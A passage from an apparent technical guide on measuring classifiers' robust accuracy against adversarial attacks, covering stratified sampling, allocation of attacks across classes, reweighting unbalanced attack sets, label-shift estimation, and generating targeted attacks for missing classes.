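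Some of the published gaps do not fit this calculation. For one attack on AlexNet, an older image network, the success rate ranged from 6.1% to 18.2%, a gap of 12.1 points, but random draws should give a gap of about 8. After Ozbulak and colleagues removed the easiest and hardest images, one gap fell to 7.6 points, although chance should still produce about 11. Their description of the sampling does not explain either result, so the exact gaps may be unreliable.

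Their comparison of easy and hard images is much stronger evidence. They ranked the images by how close the model's second choice was to its first on the unaltered image, then compared the two ends of the ranking. The table gives success rates for projected gradient descent. ViT-L is a larger version of ViT-B.

| Examples made with → tested on | 10,000 random draws, lowest to highest | Average, hardest tenth to attack | Average, easiest tenth to attack |
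|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | 41.2–54.8% | 5.6% | 94.0% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 23.9–35.2% | 7.4% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B → ViT-L | 38.7–51.2% | 27.5% | 72.8% |

The hardest and easiest tenths differ by 45 to 88 points, far more than chance would produce. The ranking uses only the model's confidence before the attack, not whether the attack succeeded, so the comparison is not circular.

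Ozbulak and colleagues did not break these results down by class, but suggested that future methods for finding unsuitable images take categories into account. They noticed that many attacks pushed images into a class similar to the true one. Classes with a close neighbour, such as cats and dogs, therefore probably have more easily attacked images, and an attack set with too many images from these classes would overestimate the attack success rate.

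The bias formula also works for groups of images within a class. In the AlexNet and SqueezeNet test, the attack success rate would rise by almost 9 points if a tenth of the attack set's images came from the easiest group instead of the hardest. An attack set can therefore match the reference mix of classes exactly and still give a biased result if a filter has kept mostly easy or mostly hard images within each class.

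## Drawing a stratified attack sample

A tester who decides in advance how many source examples to take from each class won't leave a class out by chance. Statisticians call this stratified sampling and call the groups, here the source classes, strata.

1. Split the labelled source examples by class.
2. Fix the number of examples to attack in each class, written n_k for class k.
3. Draw that many at random within each class, before looking at how the model classifies them.
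4. Attack every drawn example with the same effort: the same bound, the same attacks, and the same number of steps and restarts.
5. Calculate the robust accuracy of each class and combine the results using the reference mix.

Examples that the model misclassifies before the attack stay in the sample and count as wrong. The attack effort is the same for every class, because extra restarts for class D alone would widen the measured gap between D and the other classes.

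The procedure needs at least one source example in every class. For a class that has none, the tester has to generate attacks in another way.

### The estimate and its error

The estimate is again the sum of p_k × r_k, but with each class's measured robust accuracy in place of the true one. Suppose the tester attacks 250 examples from each of the four classes, and the classifier withstands 175, 150, 100 and 25 of the attacks on A, B, C and D. Weighting each class by its share of the examples met in use gives an estimate of 0.4 × 70% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%. A tester who forgot the weights would report 450 out of 1,000, or 45%.

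Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove that this kind of estimate is unbiased for any division into strata and any numbers per stratum, provided each stratum gets at least one example. The numbers affect only the random error, whose variance is

the sum, over all classes, of p_k² × r_k(1 − r_k) ÷ n_k.

r_k(1 − r_k) is the variance of a single attack result. It is largest when half the attacks succeed and small when nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. The square root of the whole sum is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

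The formula treats the source examples as a sample from a much larger population. A tester who attacks all 50 validation images of an ImageNet class knows the result for those 50 exactly, but usually wants to know about other images of the same class.

### Three ways to share 1,000 attacks

Proportional allocation gives each class a share of the attacks equal to its weight in the reference mix. Equal allocation gives every class the same number of attacks. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, minimises the error of the overall estimate by making n_k proportional to p_k × √(r_k(1 − r_k)). The table shows all three allocations for the example classifier, using the class mix in deployment.

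| Allocation | A | B | C | D | Standard error, overall (points) | Standard error, class D (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 1.46 | 3.0 |
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1.62 | 1.9 |
| Neyman | 400 | 321 | 214 | 65 | 1.45 | 3.7 |

A simple random sample of 1,000 inputs from the same mix would give a standard error of 1.57 points, so stratifying makes the overall estimate only slightly more precise here.

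Neyman allocation gives D the fewest attacks because D has a low weight and its results vary little, with about nine in ten attacks succeeding. The rule that is best for estimating the average therefore yields the least data on the class of most concern, and it improves on proportional allocation by only 0.01 points.

Equal allocation raises the overall standard error by only 0.16 points compared with proportional allocation, and it lowers the standard error for D by more than a third. Getting the same precision for D with proportional allocation would take 2,500 attacks.

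The equal design's loss of precision may be even smaller for the same computing time. AutoAttack stops attacking an example once it is broken, so examples from weak classes finish sooner. Suppose an example that withstands every attack takes ten times as long as one that doesn't. The equal design then takes 15% less time than the proportional one. If the tester used the saved time to attack more examples, again divided equally among the classes, the overall standard error would fall to about 1.49 points.

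Sampling equal numbers from each class also works well if a reader prefers a different reference mix. When the classes are weighted equally, the overall standard error is 1.40 points for equal allocation, 1.46 for proportional allocation and 1.54 for Neyman allocation.

Equal allocation is a poor choice when one class dominates the reference mix. Suppose one class has a weight of 91%, nine others have 1% each, and every class has a robust accuracy of 50%. With 1,000 attacks, the standard error of the overall robust accuracy is 4.6 percentage points under equal allocation and 1.6 under proportional allocation. A compromise is to give every class 50 attacks and allocate the other 500 proportionally, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points.

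The source data can also limit the choice of design. The 2,000 labelled examples described earlier include only 40 of class D, too few for any design in the table. The tester could attack all 40 and split the other 960 attacks equally between A, B and C. The overall standard error would then be 1.5 points, but D's would be 4.7.

### How many examples each class needs

For a margin of error of d at 95% confidence, a class needs about

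n = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ d²

examples, which is 96 for ±10 points and 384 for ±5. The 0.25 is the largest possible value of r_k(1 − r_k), so these numbers are safe for any class. A class with a robust accuracy near 10% needs only about 138 examples for ±5 points, but a tester rarely knows this beforehand.

Measuring the gap between two classes takes twice as many examples from each class as measuring one class to the same margin, because both results contain random error. A margin of ±10 points on the gap requires about 192 examples per class.

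CIFAR-10 has enough test images to meet these numbers. With 384 images from each of its 10 classes, the tester attacks 3,840 of the 10,000 test images. A targeted test of all 90 pairs of source and target classes needs 8,640 attacks for a margin of ±10 points per pair.

The ImageNet validation set is too small to give a margin of ±10 points for every class. That would take 96 images from each of the 1,000 classes, or 96,000 in total, and the set has 50,000. Attacking all 50 images in a class gives a margin of about ±14 points.

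New images would help, but they can change the difficulty of the test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. A sample of that size measures overall accuracy to within about one point, but it averages only ten images per class, which gives a margin of about ±31 points for a single class. Even without an attack, accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images than on the old ones, which Recht and colleagues attribute to the new images being slightly harder. Adding new images only to the thin classes could therefore make those classes look weaker than they are.

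Recent robustness benchmarks use stratified samples that are too small for results by class. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares ways of adapting pretrained image models to six datasets, using stratified test sets of at most 1,000 images to save computing time. One of the datasets, Stanford Cars, has 196 classes, so each class gets about five images. That is reasonable for comparing overall accuracy, as the study does.

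*RobustGenBench*, a collection of ready-made attacks from the Hugging Face user legolasflagstaff, has test sets of the same sizes for the same six datasets. They average between 5 and 27 images per class. A much smaller version, *RobustGenBench-sample*, has two images per class, so the score for a class could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. legolasflagstaff made this version to let reviewers for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference inspect the 22-gigabyte collection quickly, so it would be wrong to use or criticise it as a robustness test.

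### Grouping similar classes

When classes have too few images to report separately, the tester can report on groups of similar classes. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes were sorted into 50 groups of 20, attacking 96 images per group would give each group's result a margin of error of ±10 percentage points. That takes 4,800 images, slightly fewer than the 5,000 ImageNet images RobustBench uses.

The tester should choose the groups before seeing any results, and draw equally from the classes within each group unless the reference mix gives them different weights. The tester should still score predictions against the original class labels. If the groups replaced those labels, an attack that changed the prediction from one dog breed to another would no longer count as a success.

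A group result can still hide a very weak class. If 19 classes have a robust accuracy of 50% and one has 0%, the group average is 47.5%.

Another option is to keep a separate estimate for each class but use information from other classes to improve the estimates for classes with few examples. *SureMap* (2024) explains that a group's own average is unbiased but unreliable when the group is small, while the overall average is more stable but generally biased as an estimate for any one group. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a compromise from survey statistics called small area estimation, which moves each group's result towards a predicted value and moves less precise results further.

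For example, suppose similar classes have an average robust accuracy of 50%, and their true values typically differ from this by 15 points. If the classifier withstands the attack on one of five images from a class, the measured robust accuracy is 20%, but the adjusted estimate would be about 41%. If the 20% came from 50 images, the adjusted estimate would be about 25%.

This usually makes estimates more accurate on average, but it is risky when the goal is to find weak classes. A class with a true robust accuracy of 20% would look twice as robust because it had few examples. A tester who uses the method should also publish the unadjusted results and counts.

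### Starting with a pilot

Neyman allocation depends on the robust accuracies that the test is meant to measure, so testers usually sample in two stages. They attack a small pilot sample from each class, estimate r_k from it, and use the estimates to allocate the remaining attacks. The pilot results also count towards the final estimate.

A small pilot can badly distort the allocation. If the tester attacks ten examples of class D, there is a 35% chance that all ten attacks succeed. The estimated variance is then zero, and Neyman's formula allocates no further attacks to D. The tester can avoid this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each class before calculating. D's estimated robust accuracy then becomes 1/12, and its estimated standard deviation is 0.28, close to the true 0.30.

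*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) measures the loss in the estimate's accuracy in a simulation with five strata whose error rates range from 2% to 35%. It compares each method's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) with that of an ideal Neyman allocation based on the true variances. The table also gives results for a real classifier of online comments, with strata based on the classifier's confidence.

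| Method | Simulation: error relative to ideal | Real comments: error relative to ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 1.4–1.5 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Two-stage, pilot estimates taken at face value | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| TS-Neyman | 1.0–1.1 | 0.9–1.1 |

The ranges cover budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels. On the real comments, the two-stage method did worst relative to the ideal at the largest budget, because a bad pilot keeps some strata small no matter how many labels are available for the rest.

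TS-Neyman avoids this by choosing one example at a time. Before each choice, it draws a variance for every stratum from the range consistent with the results so far, and samples the stratum where one more example would reduce the error most. A stratum with few results has a wide range of plausible variances, so it still has a chance of being sampled.

Morikawa and colleagues warn that any method aimed at the average can give too few examples to strata with low weight, even when those strata matter for safety. They recommend a minimum number of examples for each stratum.

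Pilots also use up much of a small labeling budget. In one test in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), the smallest workable pilot took 20 of the 50 available labels.

In the four-class example, a pilot could reduce the overall standard error by only 0.01 points, so it would hardly be worth running for that. It is more useful for setting the number of examples per class. If the pilot estimates were accurate, the tester could reach ±5 points in every class with about 1,200 attacks, compared with 1,536 if every class got 384.

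A tester who uses the pilot to pick the weakest class should estimate that class's robust accuracy from new examples. A class can have the lowest pilot result partly through bad luck, and including that result in the estimate would make the class look weaker than it is.

### Splitting classes by difficulty

Images within a class also differ in how easy they are to attack, so a tester can divide each class into easy and hard strata, for example by using the confidence ranking that Ozbulak and colleagues used.

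Suppose class B has a robust accuracy of 60%, and half its images are easy, with a robust accuracy of 90%, while the other half are hard, with a robust accuracy of 30%. Attacking 250 images drawn at random from the whole class gives a standard error of 3.1 points. Drawing 125 at random from each half reduces it to 2.4, because the sample can no longer contain too many easy or hard images.

The benefit of stratifying depends on how well the tester can predict difficulty. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil et al., 2024) estimated an image classifier's ordinary accuracy on many datasets, using ten strata based on how likely the classifier was to be right. Stratifying reduced the number of labels needed about tenfold on CIFAR-10 compared with simple random sampling, but made no difference on another dataset. Neyman allocation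 sometimes did worse than simple random sampling because the estimated variances were wrong. The paper recommends proportional allocation as the standard choice.

The gains on language models are smaller. Liu and colleagues had a small model answer each test question ten times and sorted the questions into five strata by how much its answers varied. They then estimated a larger model's accuracy from a sample of the questions. The table gives the mean squared error on one benchmark, averaged over budgets from 50 to 800 questions.

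| Allocation across difficulty strata | Error relative to simple random sampling |
|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Approximate Neyman | 83.7% |
| Ideal Neyman | 82.8% |

Across four benchmarks, the approximate Neyman method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than simple random sampling for the same precision. Five strata did slightly better than two, three or eight, but the differences are small and may be due to chance. With a budget of 100 questions, the approximate method beat the ideal one, which should happen only because of random variation and rounding.

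Active testing goes further and gives each example its own chance of selection. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced the method, which favours examples the model is likely to get wrong. Each result is then weighted roughly in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, to keep the estimate unbiased. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to choose examples for a larger one, and typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50%.

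The weights are also a weakness, because an example that the small model wrongly considers easy is unlikely to be selected but gets a very large weight if it is. Liu and colleagues tried two versions of this weighting on tasks where models write full answers, and neither did better than simple random sampling.

Active testing was designed mainly to reduce labelling, and a robustness tester usually has labels already. Berrada and colleagues also describe a version for labelled data that reduces the number of times the tester has to run the model. This suits robustness tests, where the attacks take most of the compute. But none of these studies attacked the models, and an image that is easy to classify is not always hard to attack, so the reduction could be smaller. A tester who tries active testing should still fix the number of attacks per class and use the method only to select images within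 each class, because otherwise it may select too few images from small classes, as Neyman allocation does.

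## Reweighting results from an unbalanced attack set

A tester can often correct the result from an unbalanced attack set without running new attacks, by giving examples from underrepresented classes more weight in the average and examples from overrepresented classes less.

### Post-stratification

Post-stratification weights each example of class k by p_k/q_k, the class's weight in the reference mix divided by its share of the attack set. The weighted average is then the sum of p_k × r_k, as if the tester had sampled the classes in the reference proportions.

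Suppose the filtered attack set from the four-class example contains 1,000 examples and the classifier withstands 635 of the attacks, or 63.5%. The set has no examples of D, so the tester can only reweight the results to match the relative proportions of A, B and C in deployment.

| Class | Examples | Share of attack set | Reference mix without D | Weight | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
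| A | 550 | 55% | 44.4% | 0.81 | 70% |
| B | 350 | 35% | 33.3% | 0.95 | 60% |
| C | 100 | 10% | 22.2% | 2.22 | 40% |

The weighted result is 60%, which is correct for these three classes. Class D is still untested, so the range for all four classes remains 54% to 64%.

Unequal weights also make the result less precise. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted examples would give the same precision:

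effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size here is 1,000² ÷ 1,170, or about 854. The 95% confidence interval for the three classes runs from about 57% to 63%. Including both this sampling error and the missing class widens the range for all four classes to about 51% to 67%.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator weights each example by one over its chance of selection. Suppose the tester draws 200 examples each of A, B and C at random from the 2,000 labelled examples described earlier, and takes all 40 of D.

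| Class | Labelled examples | Attacked | Chance of selection | Weight | Attacks withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 5 | 140 |
| B | 600 | 200 | 33% | 3 | 120 |
| C | 360 | 200 | 56% | 1.8 | 80 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 100% | 1 | 4 |

Each attacked example of A stands for five in the source data. The estimate is (140 × 5 + 120 × 3 + 80 × 1.8 + 4 × 1) ÷ 2,000, or 60.4%.

This is the robust accuracy for the source data, in which D makes up 2% of the examples. To get the 55% for the class mix in deployment, the tester also has to multiply each weight by p_k and divide it by the class's share of the source data.

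Post-stratification to the source data's class mix gives the same 60.4%. Vandendijck, Faes and Hens (2016) note in *Prevalence and trend estimation from observational data with highly variable post-stratification weights* that the two methods give the same result when the chance of selection in each class equals the share of that class the tester actually drew.

Horvitz-Thompson weighting and post-stratification can give different results after a simple random draw. If the tester draws 200 of the 2,000 examples, each has a 10% chance of selection, so all the Horvitz-Thompson weights are equal. If the draw happens to include 110 examples of class A instead of the expected 100, only post-stratification corrects the excess.

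Horvitz-Thompson weights are more useful when examples within a class have different chances of selection and the tester has recorded those chances, as in active testing. When a filter has selected the examples, the tester usually doesn't know these chances, and some may be zero.

### Empty and thin classes

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that weighting by group works only if the data cover every group and the examples within each group are representative. A class with no examples fails the first condition because there is nothing to weight.

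Li (2026) makes the same point in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* about benchmarks that exclude items by a fixed rule. Seven of the ten benchmarks Li audited left out between 20% and 99.97% of the items they could have evaluated.

One of these benchmarks, WN18RR, tests how well models predict links between word meanings in the WordNet database. It kept 41,105 of 112,199 meanings. When Li added the rest as possible answers, one of 15 comparisons between models reversed. DistMult had led ConvE by 0.6 points, but ConvE led by 1.0 on the full set. Li did not test the models under attack, and the reversal disappeared under another accuracy measure, but Li could find it only by scoring the excluded answers.

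A tester can easily detect an empty class by adding up the reference weights of the classes that have examples. In the filtered set, these weights add up to 0.9 instead of 1. Software that automatically rescales the weights to add up to 1 can hide the missing class.

When a class has few examples, each one gets a very large weight. Suppose the attack set has 550 examples of A, 348 of B, 100 of C and 2 of D. Each example of D then has a weight of 0.10 ÷ 0.002 = 50 and changes the overall result by five points. If the results for the other classes equal their true values, the overall result is 54% when the classifier withstands neither attack on D, 59% when it withstands one, and 64% when it withstands both.

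The effective sample size falls to 168. This figure exaggerates the loss of precision because the formula assumes that results vary equally in every class, whereas attacks on D nearly always succeed. The actual precision is about that of a random sample of 370. The confidence interval may still be too narrow, because there is an 81% chance that both attacks on D succeed, which would make D's estimated variance zero.

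Real weights can be almost this uneven. When Vandendijck and colleagues weighted an online influenza survey in Flanders by age group, their weights ranged from 0.46 to 35.70. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), which measures what coding agents omit from their reports, the weights ranged only from 0.88 to 2.38. Reweighting raised the two main scores, 0.416 and 0.407, by about 0.009 each. The paper keeps the original scores as its main results and reports the adjusted ones alongside, so readers can see how little the weighting changes them.

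### Trimming and pooling weights

Trimming caps the largest weights and scales up the others to keep the total the same. Pooling merges a class that has few examples with another class and gives both the same weight. Both methods reduce random error but can introduce bias.

The table shows the results of applying both to the attack set with two examples of D. The true robust accuracy is 55%. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which includes bias and random error.

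| Treatment of D | Weight of each D example | Effective sample size | Average result | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 50 | 168 | 55.0% | 2.6 |
| Pooled with C | 2.9 | 698 | 57.8% | 3.4 |
| Capped at 5 | 5 | 834 | 59.5% | 4.8 |

The treatment with the largest effective sample size has the largest error, because effective sample size does not measure bias. The cap reduces D's share of the result from 10% to 1%. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* (2022) warns that capping weights this way changes the population the estimate describes.

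Vandendijck and colleagues compared these choices in a simulated survey of 5,000 people in 18 groups, with weights from about 0.4 to 25. In one version, every group had a true rate of 50%, and in another, the rates ranged from 36% to 68%.

| Method | Typical error, equal groups (points) | Typical error, different groups (points) | How often the 95% interval was right, different groups |
|---|---|---|---|
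| Full weights | 1.3 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Weights capped at 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 24% |
| No weights | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0% |

Trimming helps when the groups are similar. Robust accuracy often differs between classes by more than the 32 points in this simulation, so trimming is a risky default for robustness tests. Pooling classes is safer if independent evidence shows that they are about equally robust.

If the underrepresented class has more source examples, attacking them is better than either. Attacking the other 38 labelled examples of D would reduce the typical error from 2.6 points to 1.6 without adding bias.

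### Easy and hard examples within a class

Reweighting by class relies on the assumption that the attacked examples of a class represent the whole class. Suppose half the images in class C are easy, with a robust accuracy of 70%, and half are hard, with a robust accuracy of 10%. The class average is 40%. If a filter keeps 90% of the easy images and 30% of the hard ones, the remaining set is 75% easy and has a robust accuracy of 55%.

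In the filtered set of 1,000, the unweighted result is 65.0%. Post-stratification lowers it to 63.3%, but the correct figure for the three classes is 60%. The weights correct the class mix but increase the effect of the error in class C from 1.5 points to 3.3.

Class counts can't reveal this problem, but the tester can look for it by comparing each class's kept examples with all of that class's source examples, for instance on the model's confidence before the attack.

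If the filter kept some hard images, the tester can also weight by difficulty. In class C, weights of 0.67 for easy images and 2 for hard ones restore the 40%. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses this approach for rewritten test questions, because the rewriting succeeded more often on easy questions. It measures difficulty by the average score of several models on the original question.

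The earlier formula r_k = a_k × (1 − s_k) already corrects for a filter that removes every example the model misclassified before the attack.

ImageNet-v2, the set of new ImageNet images that Recht and colleagues collected, shows how much the selection of images within each class can matter. It has exactly ten images per class, so weighting the classes equally would not remove the drop in accuracy described earlier.

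Recht and colleagues tried to match the difficulty of the original images using the share of annotators who agreed with each label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that random error in these shares made the new set harder. The candidate images probably included many unclear ones, so an image with a high measured share was often less clear than it seemed.

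With 40 new annotators per image, the average share was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Their study did not involve attacks, but weighting robustness results by a noisy measure of difficulty could introduce the same bias.

### Sets that contain only successful attacks

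If an attack set contains only successful attacks, no weights can recover the attack success rate. The success rate within the set is 100% for every class, so any weighted average is also 100%. The same 20 successful attacks on class A could come from 25 attempts, a rate of 80%, or from 90 attempts, a rate of 22%.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports results on AdvGLUE, a benchmark of transferable text attacks. ELECTRA, a model that was not used to filter the attacks, had an average score of 93.2 on the original tasks and 41.7 on AdvGLUE. The drop shows that many of the saved attacks also work on ELECTRA, but it doesn't measure how often a new attack on ELECTRA would succeed.

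A tester can still apply class weights to a new model's results on such a set, as long as the report describes them as results on saved attacks. Comparing the new model with the models used for filtering is less fair. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering with one model can make a test unfairly hard for other models built on the same pretrained model.

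Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers often cannot correct flaws in attack success rates afterwards unless they logged the experiment in great detail. To reweight by class, they need a log that includes failed attempts and records the source class of every attempt.

### When the reference mix is uncertain

A tester who is unsure of the reference mix can calculate the result for several plausible mixes. Suppose D's share of inputs could be from 5% to 20%, while A, B and C keep their relative proportions. The filtered set has no inputs from D, so it gives only a range for overall robust accuracy, which is 57% to 62% if D's share is 5% and 48% to 68% if it is 20%.

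The tester should choose these mixes before seeing the results. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) did this for 15 language models on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. It weighted the subjects in three ways: equally, in proportion to their number of questions, and with extra weight on science and mathematics. The scores changed but the ranking did not, and the best model's lead stayed between 9.8 and 10.7 points.

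Another option is to start from one class mix and find the worst result among all mixes within a given distance of it. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) plots ImageNet error this way, from the training mix to a mix containing only the worst class. In the four-class example, moving 10 percentage points of weight from A to D lowers robust accuracy from 55% to 49%.

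### Estimating the mix from unlabelled inputs

Label-shift estimation calculates the class mix of unlabelled inputs from a classifier's predictions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) does this using the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts each class for examples of each true class.

Suppose a filter flags 95% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones in labelled data. If h is the harmful share of the unlabelled messages, then

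share flagged = 0.95 × h + 0.02 × (1 − h).

If the filter flags 11.3% of the unlabelled messages, h is 10%. With more classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per predicted class.

The method requires labelled examples of every class and a classifier that can tell the classes apart. If two classes are nearly indistinguishable to the classifier, small errors in the counts cause large errors in the estimated mix. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes. They also set negative estimates, which can occur for rare classes, to zero when retraining a classifier.

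The main assumption is that the class mix has changed but the inputs within each class have not. Attacks can break this assumption. If 10% of messages are harmful and senders disguise them so that the filter catches only 50% of them, the filter flags 6.8% of all messages. The equation then gives an estimated harmful share of 5.2%, about half the true value, so the tester gives too little weight to the class under attack.

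Newer methods mostly improve accuracy when the assumption holds. Many use the classifier's full probabilities to find the class mix that makes the unlabelled inputs most likely. Hu (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, reduced the error of the estimated mix, measured by KL divergence (how much two distributions differ), by up to 40% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports better estimates than a standard maximum-likelihood method on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

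Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proved that maximum-likelihood estimates tolerate a small share of unusual inputs, whatever those inputs look like, but left adversarial contamination to future work. A small share of all inputs can also be a large share of a rare class. For example, if 1% of messages are harmful and their senders disguise all of them, the unusual inputs make up only 1% of all messages but the entire harmful class.

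Labelling a random sample of inputs by hand avoids the assumption, as long as people can still recognise the true class after an attack. A sample of 400 would estimate a class share of 10% to within about three percentage points.

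## Generating attacks for the classes that existing data miss

Weighting existing results can't produce a result for a class missing from them, so the tester has to run new attacks. If a source class is missing, the tester needs new starting examples of that class. If a target class is missing, the tester can reuse the existing starting examples but has to aim the attacks at that class.

### New starting examples

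Labelled examples that an earlier draw or filter left out are the easiest starting examples to obtain and the most reliable. In the four-class example, the tester has 40 labelled examples of D, but none is in the filtered attack set. Attacking them takes only computing time, and their labels are as reliable as those of the other classes. The tester should restore any examples that a filter dropped because the model misclassified them, but not those that reviewers rejected for an unclear label.

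The training set often holds many more examples of a rare class than the test set, but results on training images overstate the model's accuracy. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that, without any attack, classified 98% of its training images correctly but only 80% of its validation images. Using training images would therefore raise the highest robust accuracy this network could show by 18 points. If a tester used training images for D and test images for the other classes, D's robust accuracy would look closer to theirs than it is. A very low result on training images is still informative, because new images would probably not give a higher one.

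Collecting new examples takes more work, mainly because people have to find and label them. If D makes up 10% of the inputs the classifier receives in use, a tester who labels inputs at random has to label about 1,600 to find 160 examples of D. For a class that makes up 1%, the tester would have to label about 16,000. Labelling only the inputs that the classifier classifies as D would be much quicker, but it leaves out every example of D that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier correctly classifies half of the unaltered examples of D, this shortcut would raise the measured robust accuracy on D from 10% to 20%.

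A keyword search avoids that bias. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, searched Google and Bing to build six image sets with two classes each, such as cats and dogs. For each set, on average, they gathered 14,264 images, deleted 254 duplicates, and then removed 1,854 by hand (about 13% of the remaining images) because they showed the wrong thing, were drawings or had poor quality. A tester should also compare the downloaded images with the classifier's training set, since the same pictures may be in both. Even careful collection can change the difficulty of a test, as happened with Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet images.

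For text, people can write new examples and other people can check the labels. The writers should produce ordinary texts without seeing the classifier's predictions. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier project in which writers saw a model's predictions and kept writing questions to make it fail. That produces only successful attacks, which can't be used to measure robust accuracy. Cao and colleagues consider the method expensive, so in their system software alters existing texts and people only check the results. Using few writers saves money, but 200 texts by five people probably vary less than 200 texts from real users.

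### Generated starting examples

Software can generate almost unlimited starting examples, but they are the least trustworthy kind. In *Towards Quality Assurance of Software Product Lines with Adversarial Configurations*, Temple, Acher and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier that predicts whether a video generator's configuration will produce a usable video. Only about 10% of their 4,500 labelled configurations produced unusable videos. To balance the classes, they repeatedly averaged two random unusable configurations and added the result as a new example, sometimes averaging earlier averages. This increased the number of unusable examples in the test data from roughly 400 to 3,500.

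Temple and colleagues warn that the averages may be unrealistic and add little diversity, because they lie in the middle of the existing examples. They also report that the classifier got most of the averages right. Its accuracy was 96.7% on the balanced data and 96.5% on the original data. However, Temple and colleagues had balanced the training data too, so the effect of the new test examples alone is unclear. An average of two examples tends to be more typical of its class than either example, so it is probably harder to attack.

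Averaging examples also makes a sample look larger than it is. Suppose a tester turns the 40 examples of D into 200 by averaging, and the classifier withstands 20 of the 200 attacks. The usual 95% confidence interval for robust accuracy on D runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. If the averages add no information beyond the 40 originals, the interval should be about 4% to 23%.

Averaging two examples works for tables of numbers, but averaging two photographs produces a blur. For images, a tester would use a generative model and name the class in the prompt. The generated images may show something else, so people who haven't seen the prompt should label them. The images may be easier to classify than real ones if the generator mostly produces typical examples, or stranger than real ones if they contain flaws that no camera would produce. Many strong defences were also trained partly on generated images,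 including the networks with extra data in Jin and colleagues' tests. New test images from the same generator would resemble that training data and could make the model look more robust than it is.

A tester can estimate this bias on a class C with plenty of real examples. If the classifier withstands 40% of attacks on real examples of C and 55% on generated ones, the generated examples overstate robustness on C by 15 points. With about 192 examples of each kind, the tester could measure the difference to within ten points. The bias for D could be larger or smaller, so subtracting 15 points from D's result would not reliably correct it. But a large difference on C is a good reason not to rely on generated examples of D.

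### Completing the four-class example

The tester attacks the 40 unused examples of D and 160 newly collected ones, with the same bound and attack as for the other classes. The classifier withstands the attack on 20 of the 200 examples, so its robust accuracy on D is 10%.

| | Before the new attacks | After the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on D | 0–100% | 10% (interval 6.6–14.9%) |
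| Overall, without sampling error | 54–64% | 55% |
| Overall, with sampling error | about 51–67% | about 52–58% |
| Lowest measured class | C, 40% | D, 10% |

More attacks on class D would now hardly improve the precision of the overall estimate, because D accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variance. Class C, with just 100 examples in the filtered set, accounts for more than 40%, so any further attacks should target C.

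The tester should also compare the classifier's results on the old and new examples of D. If it withstood 4 of the 40 old examples and 16 of the 160 new ones, the rates agree at 10%. New examples that were too easy might raise D's measured robust accuracy to 30%. That would triple worst-class robust accuracy but raise the overall figure by only two points, to 57%.

### Aiming an attack at a chosen class

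A neural network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. To make it predict a target class t, the attack has to raise t's score above all the others. The loss that Carlini and Wagner chose for this is

f(x′) = max(highest score of any class other than t − score of t, 0),

where x′ is the altered image. The loss is above zero as long as another class is ahead of t. The next table follows an attack that tries to turn a cat into a truck, with made-up scores.

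| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 6 | 4 | 1 | Cat | 5 |
| Partway through | 3 | 5 | 4 | Dog | 1 |
| At the end | 2 | 3 | 4 | Truck | 0 |

An untargeted attack could stop partway through, when the classifier predicts "dog". The targeted attack has to continue. With a fixed bound, the procedure is:

1. Choose a source example and a target class.
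2. Calculate how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel.
3. Shift the pixels to lower the loss, then bring the image back inside the bound.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, and restart from other random points if the attack fails.
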